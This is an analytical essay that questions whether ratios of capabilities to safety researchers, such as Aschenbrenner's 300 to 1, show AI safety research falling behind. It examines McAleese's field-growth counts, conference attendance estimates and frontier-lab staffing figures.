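# Do headcount and spending ratios show that AI safety research is falling behind?

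## The ratio argument and what it is meant to prove

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply, and many more people work on it. Those who think safety is falling behind often cite a ratio of hundreds of capabilities researchers to each safety researcher, or hundreds of dollars spent on capabilities for each dollar spent on safety. In March 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later did alignment research at OpenAI, published one such ratio in the essay *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do complex knowledge work about as well as people, or better.) He compared perhaps 100,000 capabilities researchers with about 300 alignment researchers in the world, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1, and concluded that alignment research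 was not on track.

Both figures are rough, and Aschenbrenner presented them that way. He took the 300 from a recent post and extrapolated the 100,000 from attendance at a single conference. His labels also shift between different groups. He calls the 300 alignment researchers in his opening summary and full-time technical safety researchers further down, where he adds that 300 sounds plausible "if we're counting generously". He first describes the 100,000 as capabilities researchers, then as everyone who works on machine learning or AI. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, is only one part of safety research. Safety research also includes interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), evaluations (testing what a model can and will do) and robustness (keeping it reliable under unusual or hostile conditions).

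### Terms, and the essay's other numbers

An *input ratio* divides the people, money or computing power on the capabilities side by the same kind of input on the safety side. Aschenbrenner's ratio, for example, is 300 to 1. The *comparison group* is the people or money that the safety side is compared with. It could be the whole of machine learning, or only the *frontier labs*, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A *safety share* is the percentage of a stated whole that belongs to safety. Careful headcounts use full-time equivalents (*FTE*). One FTE is the work of one full-time employee, so two half-time researchers count as one. *Compute* is computing power used to train, test, study or run AI models.

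*Dual-purpose work* makes a model both safer and more useful, so it could count on either side of the ratio. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is then trained to give answers like the ones they preferred. In *Superalignment*, a chapter of his book-length manuscript *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner found it ironic that safety researchers had invented the method that did most for AI's commercial success.

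*Lag*, finally, means safety knowledge growing more slowly than rising AI capability requires. A headcount measures neither the growth nor the requirement.

The 2023 essay also includes guesses, most of them in a footnote, of how many people at individual companies work on scalable alignment, the problem of aligning systems so capable that humans can no longer check their work. The guess for Anthropic also includes people working on interpretability.

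| Where | Safety side | Stated whole | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | about 300 | about 100,000 researchers | 0.3% |
| OpenAI | about 7 | about 400 staff | just under 2% |
| DeepMind | 10–20 | more than 1,000 staff | at most 2% |
| Anthropic | 20–30 | somewhat over 100 staff | roughly 20–25% |

Google Brain, then still separate from DeepMind, had almost nobody working on safety. Aschenbrenner called the ratio at the labs "a little better" than the worldwide one, but by his own numbers OpenAI's safety share was about six times the world's and Anthropic's was around seventy times. The company figures are also stricter, since they count only particular kinds of safety work, while the world figure covers technical safety generally. The essay therefore contains both alarming and fairly comforting figures.

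### From headcount to lag

If headcounts are to show that safety research lags, the argument has to run something like this:

1. Far more people, money and compute go into capabilities research than into safety research.
2. Output follows inputs, so capabilities research advances faster.
3. Safety must keep pace with capability, because more capable systems need more safety knowledge.
4. So safety research lags.

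The ratio is evidence that the inputs are unequal. One can dispute the 300 or the 100,000, but a count is the right kind of evidence for this claim. The argument then assumes that output follows inputs and that safety has to keep pace.

Aschenbrenner has given reasons to doubt the simplest form of the claim about output. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he estimates that perhaps a thousand people across all the labs do most of the work of improving the algorithms behind frontier models. Academic machine learning has at least tens of thousands of researchers but contributes far less to that progress. His friend James Bradbury thinks this is because academics lack the compute to run the experiments that matter. Aschenbrenner prefers other explanations. He thinks the academics number only in the thousands after adjusting for quality, that until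 recently most of them didn't study large language models, and that they lack detailed know-how the labs keep to themselves. On either account, many researchers have added little to the frontier, and people like them must make up a good part of the 100,000.

In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner imagines AI systems multiplying research effort by a million. He expects this to speed up algorithmic progress about tenfold, which he considers conservative, because the compute available for experiments would stay limited. If the same relationship held generally, which he does not claim, pace would grow as the sixth root of effort, and a 300-fold advantage in people, with equal compute, would make research about 2.6 times as fast. The true figure may well be higher, but the same headcount ratio is compatible with any speedup between 2.6-fold and 300-fold, a range that implies very different lags.

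Keeping pace is even harder to define, because nobody has a common unit for the two kinds of output. In a reply to the essay on LessWrong, an online forum, one reader called the two "fundamentally asymmetric". The reader argued that a capabilities researcher may need only one way to improve a system, gets quick feedback, and can break things and start again. An alignment researcher has to find all the ways things might go wrong, and experiments on today's models may not carry over to future ones built differently. If that reader is right, even a 1 to 1 ratio might be too low. If instead a few good safety ideas are enough and every developer can copy them, 300 people might be enough. The ratio doesn't show what level would be acceptable, so that has to be established separately.

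The worry that safety research is falling behind can also be argued without headcounts. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that technical safety work is slow and human institutions adapt slowly, while AI moves fast. Its example is commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights but took decades to get there, even though everyone had a strong interest in safe planes. This argument would be equally strong whether the ratio were 10 to 1 or 300 to 1. It also suggests a limit on what hiring can achieve, because flying presumably became safe partly through accumulated experience.

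### Four conclusions from one number

People draw at least four conclusions from the ratio, and each needs something different to be true.

The mildest conclusion drawn from the ratio is that the field is neglected, so one more good researcher would make a real difference. The ratio comes close to showing this, though mostly because the absolute number of safety researchers is small. The 100,000 capabilities researchers mainly provide contrast. Another LessWrong reader took the same figures as grounds for hope, because they meant that humanity had not yet tried to solve alignment. This reader also told people who avoid the field for fear of accidentally advancing capabilities that one more capabilities researcher would add little to the existing 100,000.

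That the field is behind is a much stronger claim, and it needs the whole chain of steps above. Aschenbrenner held it, but mostly on other grounds. What made the problem vivid to him, he wrote, was "actually looking at the research" rather than the numbers. He went through five strands of work and found each wanting:

- The Alignment Research Center, led by Paul Christiano, was pursuing mathematical theory, whereas progress in deep learning had come from experiment.
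- Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, might yield insights but probably not soon enough if AGI was near.
- RLHF worked on current models, but relies on human judges and so would fail once those judges could no longer follow what a model was doing.
- Using AI systems to help humans supervise other AI systems was the closest thing to a plausible plan. He found it unambitious, and too dependent on events unfolding slowly enough.
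- Abstract work on decision theory, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and among independent researchers, was too far from real systems to help.

This is a judgement about the quality of the research, and whether it is correct doesn't depend on the headcount. If Aschenbrenner was right, tripling the field with the same mix of projects would have lowered the ratio to about 100 to 1 but left most of the problem unsolved. One critic on LessWrong thought the survey strawmanned people and that Aschenbrenner was at least as confused about what the difficulties were as the researchers he faulted. The critic also doubted that money and better machine-learning talent would solve a problem of this kind. The two disagreed about which research would help, and that question has to come before the question of how many people should do it.

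A third conclusion is that the companies are not serious about safety, but supporting it requires knowing why the teams are small. In the 2023 essay, Aschenbrenner explicitly declined to blame OpenAI. He wrote that it would have loved to hire more alignment researchers, but few great ones were working on the problem. A LessWrong reader who had applied to DeepMind's scalable alignment team described a different bottleneck, a small and fixed number of jobs. The same reader pointed out that it is hard to become a strong candidate without access to models near the cutting edge, and that this access is mostly available inside the labs. A shortage of applicants and a shortage of jobs produce the same ratios. Only a shortage of jobs is much evidence of a company's priorities, and even then it matters who set the limit and why.

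By 2024, after a year at OpenAI, Aschenbrenner had become much harsher. In *The Project*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* that argues for a government-led AGI effort, he writes that the labs have not shown the "competence, trustworthiness, or seriousness" required by the danger they themselves describe. In *Superalignment*, he complains that no lab has shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety, and he calls their safety committees "pretty meaningless". He bases these criticisms on the labs' conduct, which is better evidence for them than a headcount, but he gives an insider's verdict and does not document it case by case.

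The fourth conclusion, a hopeful one, is that slow progress so far is weak evidence of how hard alignment is. Aschenbrenner called the record "~zero evidence" against tractability, arguing that the effort spent on alignment would not have been enough to build GPT-4 either. If so small an effort would have produced little whether the problem was easy or hard, we can't infer its difficulty from the lack of results. But "zero" goes too far, because a few hundred people would probably have found a very easy solution if there were one, so their failure is some evidence that no very easy solution exists. The argument also weakens as the field grows.

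Removing evidence against a solution also doesn't supply evidence for one. Some LessWrong readers made this point, and one objected that the headline "Alignment is a solvable problem" had too little support. Aschenbrenner did have positive reasons. He thought alignment was becoming an experimental science, and he hoped to draw talent from the enormous machine-learning community, which makes the 100,000 potential recruits as well as competitors. He could therefore hold that the field was badly behind and that the problem was solvable, and he put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad within twenty years at about 5%.

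### The numbers in *Situational Awareness*

The central forecast of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 4, 2024) is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and go from roughly human level to far beyond it, perhaps in under a year. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) argues that Aschenbrenner's case for imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. This objection matters for any claim that safety research is falling behind, because a small field can do more in twenty years than in three.

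In a short passage in *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner writes that only "maybe a few dozen serious researchers" are working on how to control AI systems much smarter than humans, and he repeats his earlier claim that nobody is on the ball. He doesn't compare that number with a count of capabilities researchers or compute a ratio. In the earlier chapter, he estimates that a thousand people do most of the frontier algorithmic work, which would give a ratio of something like 20 or 40 to 1. That is far below 300 to 1 because the comparison group shrank much more than his count of safety researchers, which also fell to a fraction of its former size.

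In *Parting Thoughts*, the manuscript's closing chapter, Aschenbrenner guesses that perhaps a few hundred people in the world understand what is about to happen. He means people who share a certain picture of the near future, whatever their job, so the figure is not a count of safety researchers, though it resembles the 300 given for 2023.

He gives no percentage for compute. In *Superalignment* he writes that during the intelligence explosion labs should be ready, if necessary, to put "a large fraction of their compute" into alignment research done by AI systems. He later lists devoting "a large majority of compute" to alignment research among the hard decisions that nobody is on track to make. Only the second phrase necessarily means more than half. The recommendation is also conditional and concerns a future in which AI systems do the research, not the share of a 2024 research budget that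 should have gone to safety. The chapter's one definite proportion is for monitoring, where watching untrustworthy models may take as much compute as running them. That compute would go toward operating AI systems, so it does not belong in a research share.

Aschenbrenner also uses the small number of researchers differently than he did in 2023. He still cites it to argue for a larger effort, but he now sees "a pretty reasonable shot" that existing approaches will mostly work for the first systems somewhat beyond human level, even with only a few dozen researchers, because so many easy gains remain. He is worried about the next stage, when AI systems would do both alignment and capabilities research. Automated alignment research might not keep up, he argues, because alignment has fewer trustworthy measures of success and an international race would push everyone toward capabilities. Neither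 reason depends on how many people work on safety today. His 2023 figure of 300 counted technical safety researchers in general, while his 2024 figure of a few dozen counted only those seriously working on superhuman systems, so the difference between them doesn't show that the field shrank.

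## Counting safety researchers

The 300 in Aschenbrenner's ratio matches a count that Stephen McAleese published in 2022. He estimated that there were about 300 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety research and another 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published that September, raised the estimates to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The combined total of 1,100 is still the usual starting point. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, used it in a 2026 article on losing control of AI, though it suspected that the true number was higher.

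### From a list of organisations to a total

The method has four steps:

1. List the organisations. In 2025 McAleese searched with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and used data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a fellowship that trains safety researchers.
2. Estimate the FTEs at each one. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess".
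3. Add them up. The technical table comes to 629 FTEs. Three of the organisations in it, with 25 FTEs between them, have closed or left technical research, which leaves 604. The non-technical rows add up to 489, which he gives as 500.
4. Work out a total for each year since 2010 and fit a curve. For technical safety he fitted exponential growth of 24% a year in organisations and 21% a year in FTEs.

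The first two steps involve a lot of judgement. In 2022 McAleese gave a low and a high estimate for every organisation. His technical rows added up to 277, which he rounded to 300, with low and high totals of 99 and 558. He gave no ranges in 2025, but that count involved the same kind of guesswork, so 604 is best read as several hundred, perhaps a thousand.

The two counts also differ in whom they include. About 80 of the 277 people in 2022 were counted in a row called "Other", for independent researchers, students and academics outside the listed organisations. The 2025 table has no such row, though it lists two individuals by name and more university groups than the 2022 count did.

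### Checking the 2025 table

A reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice in the technical table, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in another. McAleese called this a mistake and merged the rows into one of 30, which lowered the active total from 620 to 604. He left the old sum of 645 at the foot of the table. The correction changed the total by less than 3%, but it suggests how uncertain a single row can be, since the same small organisation has been listed at 10, 40 and 30 FTEs.

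People who knew particular organisations disputed other rows:

| Organisation | McAleese's FTEs | What a reader said |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 30 technical | the safety team is now 40 or more |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 10 technical | about 18, according to a member |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 non-technical | perhaps a quarter of them relevant, according to a member |

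The largest technical organization listed is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, with 50 FTEs. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, which together make up 14% of the technical total. The Stanford Center for AI Safety has 20, more than OpenAI. One reader found the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind surprisingly small. McAleese replied that he had worked partly from the companies' research agendas and publications, and had counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He conceded that his estimates might be too low, because both companies had grown fast and many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

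Some rows probably overcount researchers. The technical table includes MATS (20 FTEs), Constellation (18) and the London Initiative for AI Safety (10). 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists MATS as a training fellowship and the other two as coworking and event spaces. Some of these 48 people may do research, but a count of researchers shouldn't include all of them.

### Why the growth rates disagree

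An increase from 300 in 2022 to 604 in 2025 is growth of 26% a year, or 27% with the uncorrected figure of 620. McAleese's fitted rate of 21% is also correct, but it measures something different.

The 26% figure comes from comparing two separate surveys, the second of which had a broader scope. The 21% figure comes from the 2025 table alone. To estimate totals for past years, McAleese assumed that every organisation had been its 2025 size since the year it began. Anthropic's 40 people are therefore all counted from 2021, and DeepMind's 30 from 2010. Fitting an exponential to yearly totals rebuilt from the table in this way reproduces the 21%.

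In that rebuilt series the total for 2022 is 386, not 300. The extra 86 people are a mixture of those he missed in 2022 and those whom organisations hired later, whom the method backdates. Growth over the last three years then looks much slower:

| Comparison | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 survey (300) to 2025 survey (604) | 3 years | 26% |
| 2025 table only, 386 to 604 | 3 years | 16% |
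| 2025 table only, fitted curve | 15 years | 21% |

None of these figures measures hiring accurately. The series built from the 2025 table can rise only when a new organisation appears, so it misses hiring at existing ones, which may account for much of the growth at the frontier labs. The early totals are too high for the same reason. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then researching existential risk from AI, compared with 56 in the rebuilt series. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Starting from 30 instead of 56 would raise average annual growth over the following decade from 27% to 35%.

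In 2022 McAleese had instead assumed that each organisation grew in a straight line from almost nothing to its current size. This lowers the estimates of past headcount and makes the growth curve steeper, and he got 28% a year. That model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. He counted 604, and describes the difference as an error of about 20%. He still lowered his growth rate from 28% to 21% because he had changed how he estimated past headcount, so the lower rate doesn't show that growth slowed.

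The flattening at the end of the curve is equally unreliable evidence of a slowdown. A commenter thought the last points looked more like an S-curve, with growth levelling off. McAleese replied that he had made the count in September, before all of the year's new organisations could be included. That is a reasonable explanation, but the curve would also flatten if the field had moved from founding organisations to enlarging them, because the estimate assumes that each organisation's size stays constant.

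The problem is worse for non-technical work. A rise from 100 to 500 people in three years would be 71% a year, but McAleese reports roughly 30%. He calls his model linear, and linear growth has no constant percentage rate, so the 30% must be some kind of average. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 people in the 2025 table. About half of the apparent increase since the 2022 survey therefore comes from a wider list or backdated hiring, and the other half comes from new bodies such as the European AI Office (50 FTEs).

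### Whom a list of organisations misses

McAleese also posted *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. There, the member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected to more than the one disputed row. This critic thought McAleese had really counted "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". That leaves out academics who do safety research, even full-time, without using the label or belonging to such an organisation, and the critic knew of many from experience. Some people at safety organisations don't work on safety, but the critic expected the count to miss more people than it wrongly included.

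McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. He gave the example of a researcher who describes their subject as language models and splits their time between benchmarks and new alignment methods. This researcher should count as perhaps half an FTE, but a survey that starts from a list of safety organisations counts them as zero. McAleese said he might add an "other" category to reduce the problem.

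The critic also pointed out that Chinese research groups were missing, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety. The technical table lists one group clearly based in China, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. Other readers named policy organisations that McAleese had left out, and one thought dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work were missing. McAleese said he had never come across the ones they named and would work on adding them.

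The policy table may also count too many people. The Leverhulme Centre's 25 FTEs cover a broad mix of AI ethics, governance and humanities research, and the member who commented expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he had tried to guess what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on safety, and may have guessed too high in some cases. If a quarter of the Leverhulme Centre's FTEs work on safety, the table should list about 6.

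A LessWrong reader estimated the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. In 2022, McAleese estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for 2016 was more than 100. The reader argued that if each new survey finds people who had been working all along, the true number today is probably 50–100% higher than the current count of 604, or between 900 and 1,200. McAleese agreed that he had added organisations, but said he had also stopped assuming gradual growth, which raises the estimates for early years even if no new researchers are found. This change affects the estimate for 2022 less, because fewer years of growth are involved, and he revised that estimate from 300 to 386, or by 29%. Applying the same correction to 604 gives about 780. The reader seems right that the count is too low, but a 50–100% correction seems too large, at least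 if this is the only evidence for it.

### Larger counts

In 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* estimated that about 400 people were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. A separate, very uncertain estimate put the number of people in complementary roles at 800. Including them raises the 2023 total to about 1,200.

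80,000 Hours has since raised its estimate considerably. In its 2026 article, it estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks, a figure sometimes repeated as "several thousand", and adds that not all of them focus on AI systems that seek power. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* has nearly the same estimate. Neither article includes a list or a calculation. 80,000 Hours says it went above 1,100 because McAleese included only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. That isn't quite accurate, since he also included the European AI Office, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, but he did leave out unbranded academic work.

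Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader of his newsletter that he was "pretty confident" the number of people working on misalignment was in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. He based this on his knowledge of the organisations in the field. He also mentioned newer estimates that 80,000 Hours had commissioned from a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record), but these were unpublished when he wrote.

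Some indirect evidence supports a figure above 1,100. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses on AI safety, and according to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 of the people it has reached now have full-time roles in the field. That would be about nine in ten people in a field of 1,100, so either the field is a good deal larger or BlueDot uses a looser definition of a safety role, and probably both are true. The same article cites an estimate by two other training organisations that about 2,000 research fellows will go through safety programmes in 2026. If each fellowship lasts three months, a common length for such programmes, the fellows would add around 500 FTEs for the year, nearly as many as McAleese's entire technical table. However, most of them are newcomers, and many are still learning how to do the work.

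Another way to count safety researchers is by their publications, regardless of employer. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve venues for machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed 9,634 authors as purely safety, 7,264 as purely ethics and the rest as mixed.

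The 9,634 "purely safety" authors are those whose papers in the filtered set matched safety keywords and no ethics keywords. This number overstates how many safety researchers there are, because Roytburg and Miller had already removed everything outside safety and ethics. A purely safety author may have written one paper on robustness and thirty on making models faster. Only 1,233 of the 9,634 had two or more papers in the set. If each of the other 8,401 had spent three months on their single paper, together they would have contributed about 2,100 years of work, equivalent to 350 full-time researchers over six years. McAleese's critics are right that many academics are missing from the count, but those academics amount to far fewer full-time researchers.

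The 1,233 repeat authors are a better guide to how many people have a sustained interest. Another 2,328 repeat authors published a mixture of safety and ethics work, and including them brings the total to 3,561. Both figures cover six years, so some of these people have since moved on. The survey also leaves out preprints and researchers who publish mainly on forums or company websites.

### Work that belongs on both sides

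All these counts assume that a researcher's work is either safety or something else, but the two are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. The model becomes safer if raters prefer a refusal to a recipe for a poison, and more useful if they prefer a working program to a broken one. The same engineers can run the same procedure for both purposes, often at the same time. 80,000 Hours lists the technique among the ways to give AI systems safe goals, and notes that developers use it on most frontier models. An engineer who improves it is therefore doing alignment research under that list, although the company's accounts would class the work as product development.

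Interpretability research can also serve both safety and product development. Its main safety purpose is to uncover dangerous aims that a model's behaviour doesn't show, but an engineer could use the same methods to find out why a model makes arithmetic mistakes and then fix it. Human feedback improves the product immediately, whereas the product benefit of interpretability is often only a possibility, so someone counting safety researchers might reasonably treat the two differently.

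Classifying researchers whose work serves both safety and capabilities differently can change the ratio a lot when the comparison group is small. Imagine a company with 100 researchers, of whom 70 clearly work on capabilities, 10 clearly work on safety and 20 do work that serves both. If the 20 count as safety researchers, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers is 70 to 30, or 2.3 to 1. If they count as capabilities researchers, it is 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. Splitting them evenly gives 4 to 1. When the comparison group is 100,000 researchers worldwide, reclassifying a few hundred people hardly changes the capabilities count, but it can still halve the safety count.

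The right rule for counting safety researchers depends on the claim being made. An estimate of how much effort goes into methods that make today's models behave should include work on human feedback, but an estimate of how many people would work on safety if it brought no commercial benefit should leave most of that work out. Intention is a poor test in either case, because people with the same job may have different motives and the effect of their research doesn't depend on those motives.

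### A narrow, a middle and a broad total

McAleese's table shows how much the count depends on the definition of a safety researcher. He assigned each technical organisation to a single category. Organisations in interpretability have 122 active FTEs, including all 40 at Anthropic, and those in language-model safety have 82, including OpenAI's 15. Excluding both categories removes most of the work that might also improve a product, but it removes too much, because a good deal of the research in both has little commercial use. Also excluding the 48 people at training and coworking organisations and the 5 who forecast AI progress at the research group Epoch AI leaves 347.

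| Definition | Who counts | Safety side | Ratio to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | technical FTEs, without dual-purpose categories, training, coworking or forecasting | about 350 | about 290 to 1 |
| Middle | all technical FTEs in McAleese's corrected table | about 600 | about 165 to 1 |
| Broad | everyone working on major AI risks, in any role | a few thousand, here 3,000 | about 33 to 1 |

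The last column uses Aschenbrenner's 100,000 in every row, so the ratio varies only with the safety count. The ratio changes almost ninefold between the narrow and the broad definition, far more than any plausible error in McAleese's addition would change it.

The middle definition is the most defensible for comparing researchers with researchers, though including people outside the listed organisations might bring its total to 800 or 1,000. The narrow total is a minimum, useful mainly for testing whether an argument holds under the strictest definition. The broad total includes lawyers, campaigners and civil servants, so comparing it with 100,000 machine-learning researchers makes the safety side look better staffed than it is, unless the capabilities side also includes the people who lobby for AI companies, raise their money and sell their products. McAleese's popular total of 1,100 has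 the same flaw, since nearly half of it is non-technical.

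## Choosing whom to compare them with

Aschenbrenner's estimate of 100,000 capabilities researchers, used in every ratio in that table, rests on less evidence than McAleese's safety counts. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cites only one conference to support it, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which by his figure drew 30,000 people in 2021. He doesn't explain how he got from 30,000 to 100,000, which would be a little over three researchers for every attendee.

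### The conference behind the estimate

ICML 2021 had 8,863 attendees, not 30,000, according to fact sheets from ICML (2024) and ICML (2026). All of them attended online. The higher number probably comes from the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), which gives 29,540. According to a footnote in the report, that count was high because ICML had used session visitors as a proxy for attendees. Anyone who visited several sessions was presumably counted several times.

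Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025), which repeats the AI Index series, attributes the 2021 spike to the online format. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 2020 conference was online too. ICML's own figures show no spike in 2021, with attendance falling from 10,806 in 2020 to 8,863 in 2021 and 7,103 in 2022, when people could attend in person again.

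Applying Aschenbrenner's multiplier to 8,863 gives about 30,000 researchers worldwide, which would have made his ratio about 100 to 1 instead of 300 to 1. His estimate of 100,000 could still be roughly right, even if the evidence for it was wrong. The Stanford AI Index counted 88,760 attendees at 16 major AI conferences in 2021, and replacing its inflated ICML figure with ICML's own lowers the total to about 68,000. That total counts people who went to several of these conferences more than once and leaves out the many researchers who went to none, so it is only precise enough to suggest that there were tens of thousands of researchers.

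More recent attendance figures would raise the estimate again. When ICML 2026 opened in Seoul, it had 20,456 people attending in person and 2,333 online, and the same multiplier gives about 76,000 researchers. But the 2025 conference had somewhat over 8,000 attendees, and the number of machine-learning researchers can't have nearly tripled in a year. ICML also received 24,661 papers in 2026, around 2.6 times as many as its acceptance figures imply for 2024. Some of that increase is real growth in the field, and some may be the same people writing more papers with AI tools. On this evidence, 100,000 was probably too high for 2021 and is a reasonable guess for 2026, give or take a factor of two.

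### How many of them work on frontier models

Whatever the total, most of these people do not build systems like ChatGPT. ICML says its participants include academic and industrial researchers, entrepreneurs, engineers and graduate students, and its application areas include computational biology and robotics. AIhub's *What's coming up at #ICML2021?* (2021) lists invited talks on drug discovery, the science of ice and snow, molecular science and decoding speech from the brain. Organisers probably choose invited speakers partly for breadth, so the talks are more varied than the field as a whole, but they give some idea of who the 100,000 are.

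Many people who attend large machine learning conferences are students. The Stanford AI Index reports that almost half of the participants surveyed at a 2021 workshop for women in machine learning, held alongside a large conference, were doctoral students. Such a workshop probably attracts a higher proportion of students than the main conference does. Doctoral students do research, but few can train a frontier model.

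If the thousand or so people whom Aschenbrenner credited in 2024 with most frontier algorithmic work had all attended ICML in 2021, they would have made up about 11% of attendees. The real share must have been smaller, since some of them would have stayed away and the group was probably smaller in 2021.

There is still a case for the wider comparison group, because ideas spread between parts of machine learning and nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. Aschenbrenner's essay lists skip connections, a small change that lets training signals pass more easily through a deep network, among the biggest breakthroughs in deep learning. They became popular through work on image recognition and are now standard in language models, so a count of capabilities researchers in the early 2010s would have been wrong to exclude people working on image recognition.

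But anyone who counts capabilities researchers this loosely should count safety researchers the same way. If the 100,000 includes a robotics student because the work might someday help a frontier model, then the safety count should include an academic with a single paper on robustness. The closest thing to such a count is Roytburg and Miller's 9,634 "purely safety" authors, which lowers the ratio to about 10 to 1. Because that number covers six years, the true ratio between the two loose counts is higher. It is still likely to be far below 300 to 1, which comes from dividing a loose count of capabilities researchers by a strict count of safety researchers.

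### Olson's count at four companies

Comparing safety staff with their colleagues at the same companies avoids having to guess the size of a worldwide profession. Parmy Olson (2026) made this comparison in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

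Olson calls the 3.4% figure "a rough estimate". Mentat notes that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety role" is undefined, though alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, content moderation and policy are different jobs. A 3.4% share of staff also doesn't mean a 3.4% share of spending, so a headcount can't settle Olson's opening comparison between investment in safety roles and the money going into more powerful systems.

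Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post based on the column, also extends the plane comparison beyond the original count to the whole AI industry. McAleese's 2025 survey found 1,100 people in the field, only 85 of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

For OpenAI alone, Mentat gives about 200 safety staff, against two or three at xAI. Zico Kolter, whom Fortune (2025) profiled as the head of OpenAI's safety panel, gave the same figure for OpenAI during the court battle between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. As reported in The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), he listed the teams he had in mind:

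- safety systems, which builds guardrails and runs evaluations
- preparedness, which handles the company's framework for severe risks
- alignment, which helps train models to act in line with human values
- model policy, which writes the specification of how models should behave
- other teams that carry out investigations.

McAleese put OpenAI's technical safety staff at 15 in September 2025. OpenAI may have hired more in the following months, but probably not enough to explain a thirteenfold difference. Most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Kolter's 200 includes people who write policy for models or investigate how customers use them, which can prevent harm without being research. Some of the evaluation and preparedness staff fit the definition of safety research, so the number of safety researchers at OpenAI is probably between 15 and 200. There is also reason to expect a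 generous count from Kolter, because he sits on OpenAI's board and the company's conduct was at issue in court.

The definition also changes which company looks most committed to safety. If the 200 are part of Olson's 373, OpenAI has more than half of the safety staff at the four companies, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic together have about 170. In McAleese's table, those two together have 70 and OpenAI has 15, which is 18% of the three companies' total.

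### Why total staff is a poor comparison group

Olson's 11,000 includes salespeople, lawyers, recruiters and accountants, who don't directly make AI systems more capable. Their number can rise quickly for reasons unrelated to research. The Information reported that OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, which matches Aschenbrenner's "about 400", and 770 later that year. If the scalable alignment team had stayed at 7 people, its share of the company would have fallen from 1.9% to 0.9%.

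Anthropic's total is even harder to establish. The Information reported that it grew from 85 to 300 people during 2023. Olson put it at roughly 2,000 in a February 2026 column quoted in englundmacro's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026). Intelligibberish gave approximately 1,500 the following month, and Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* gave roughly 5,000 in June. McAleese's 40 safety researchers would be 2%, 2.7% or 0.8% of the company under the three 2026 totals. Some of the spread reflects hiring, but some must be error, since Anthropic surely didn't shrink by a quarter between February and March.

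Job advertisements give an idea of whom the companies are hiring. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, analyzes openings at the leading labs in early March 2026. Sales and related roles ("go-to-market" in the study) had become the largest category at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
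|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| of which helping customers adopt AI | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Denain and Hutcheson also found 21 openings at OpenAI for work on its own chips, which they give as 3% of its listed roles. That implies about 700 openings in all, of which roughly 200 were in sales and 50 in research. They warn that job listings show the roles a company is trying to fill, not its current staff. One listing may lead to one hire, ten or none.

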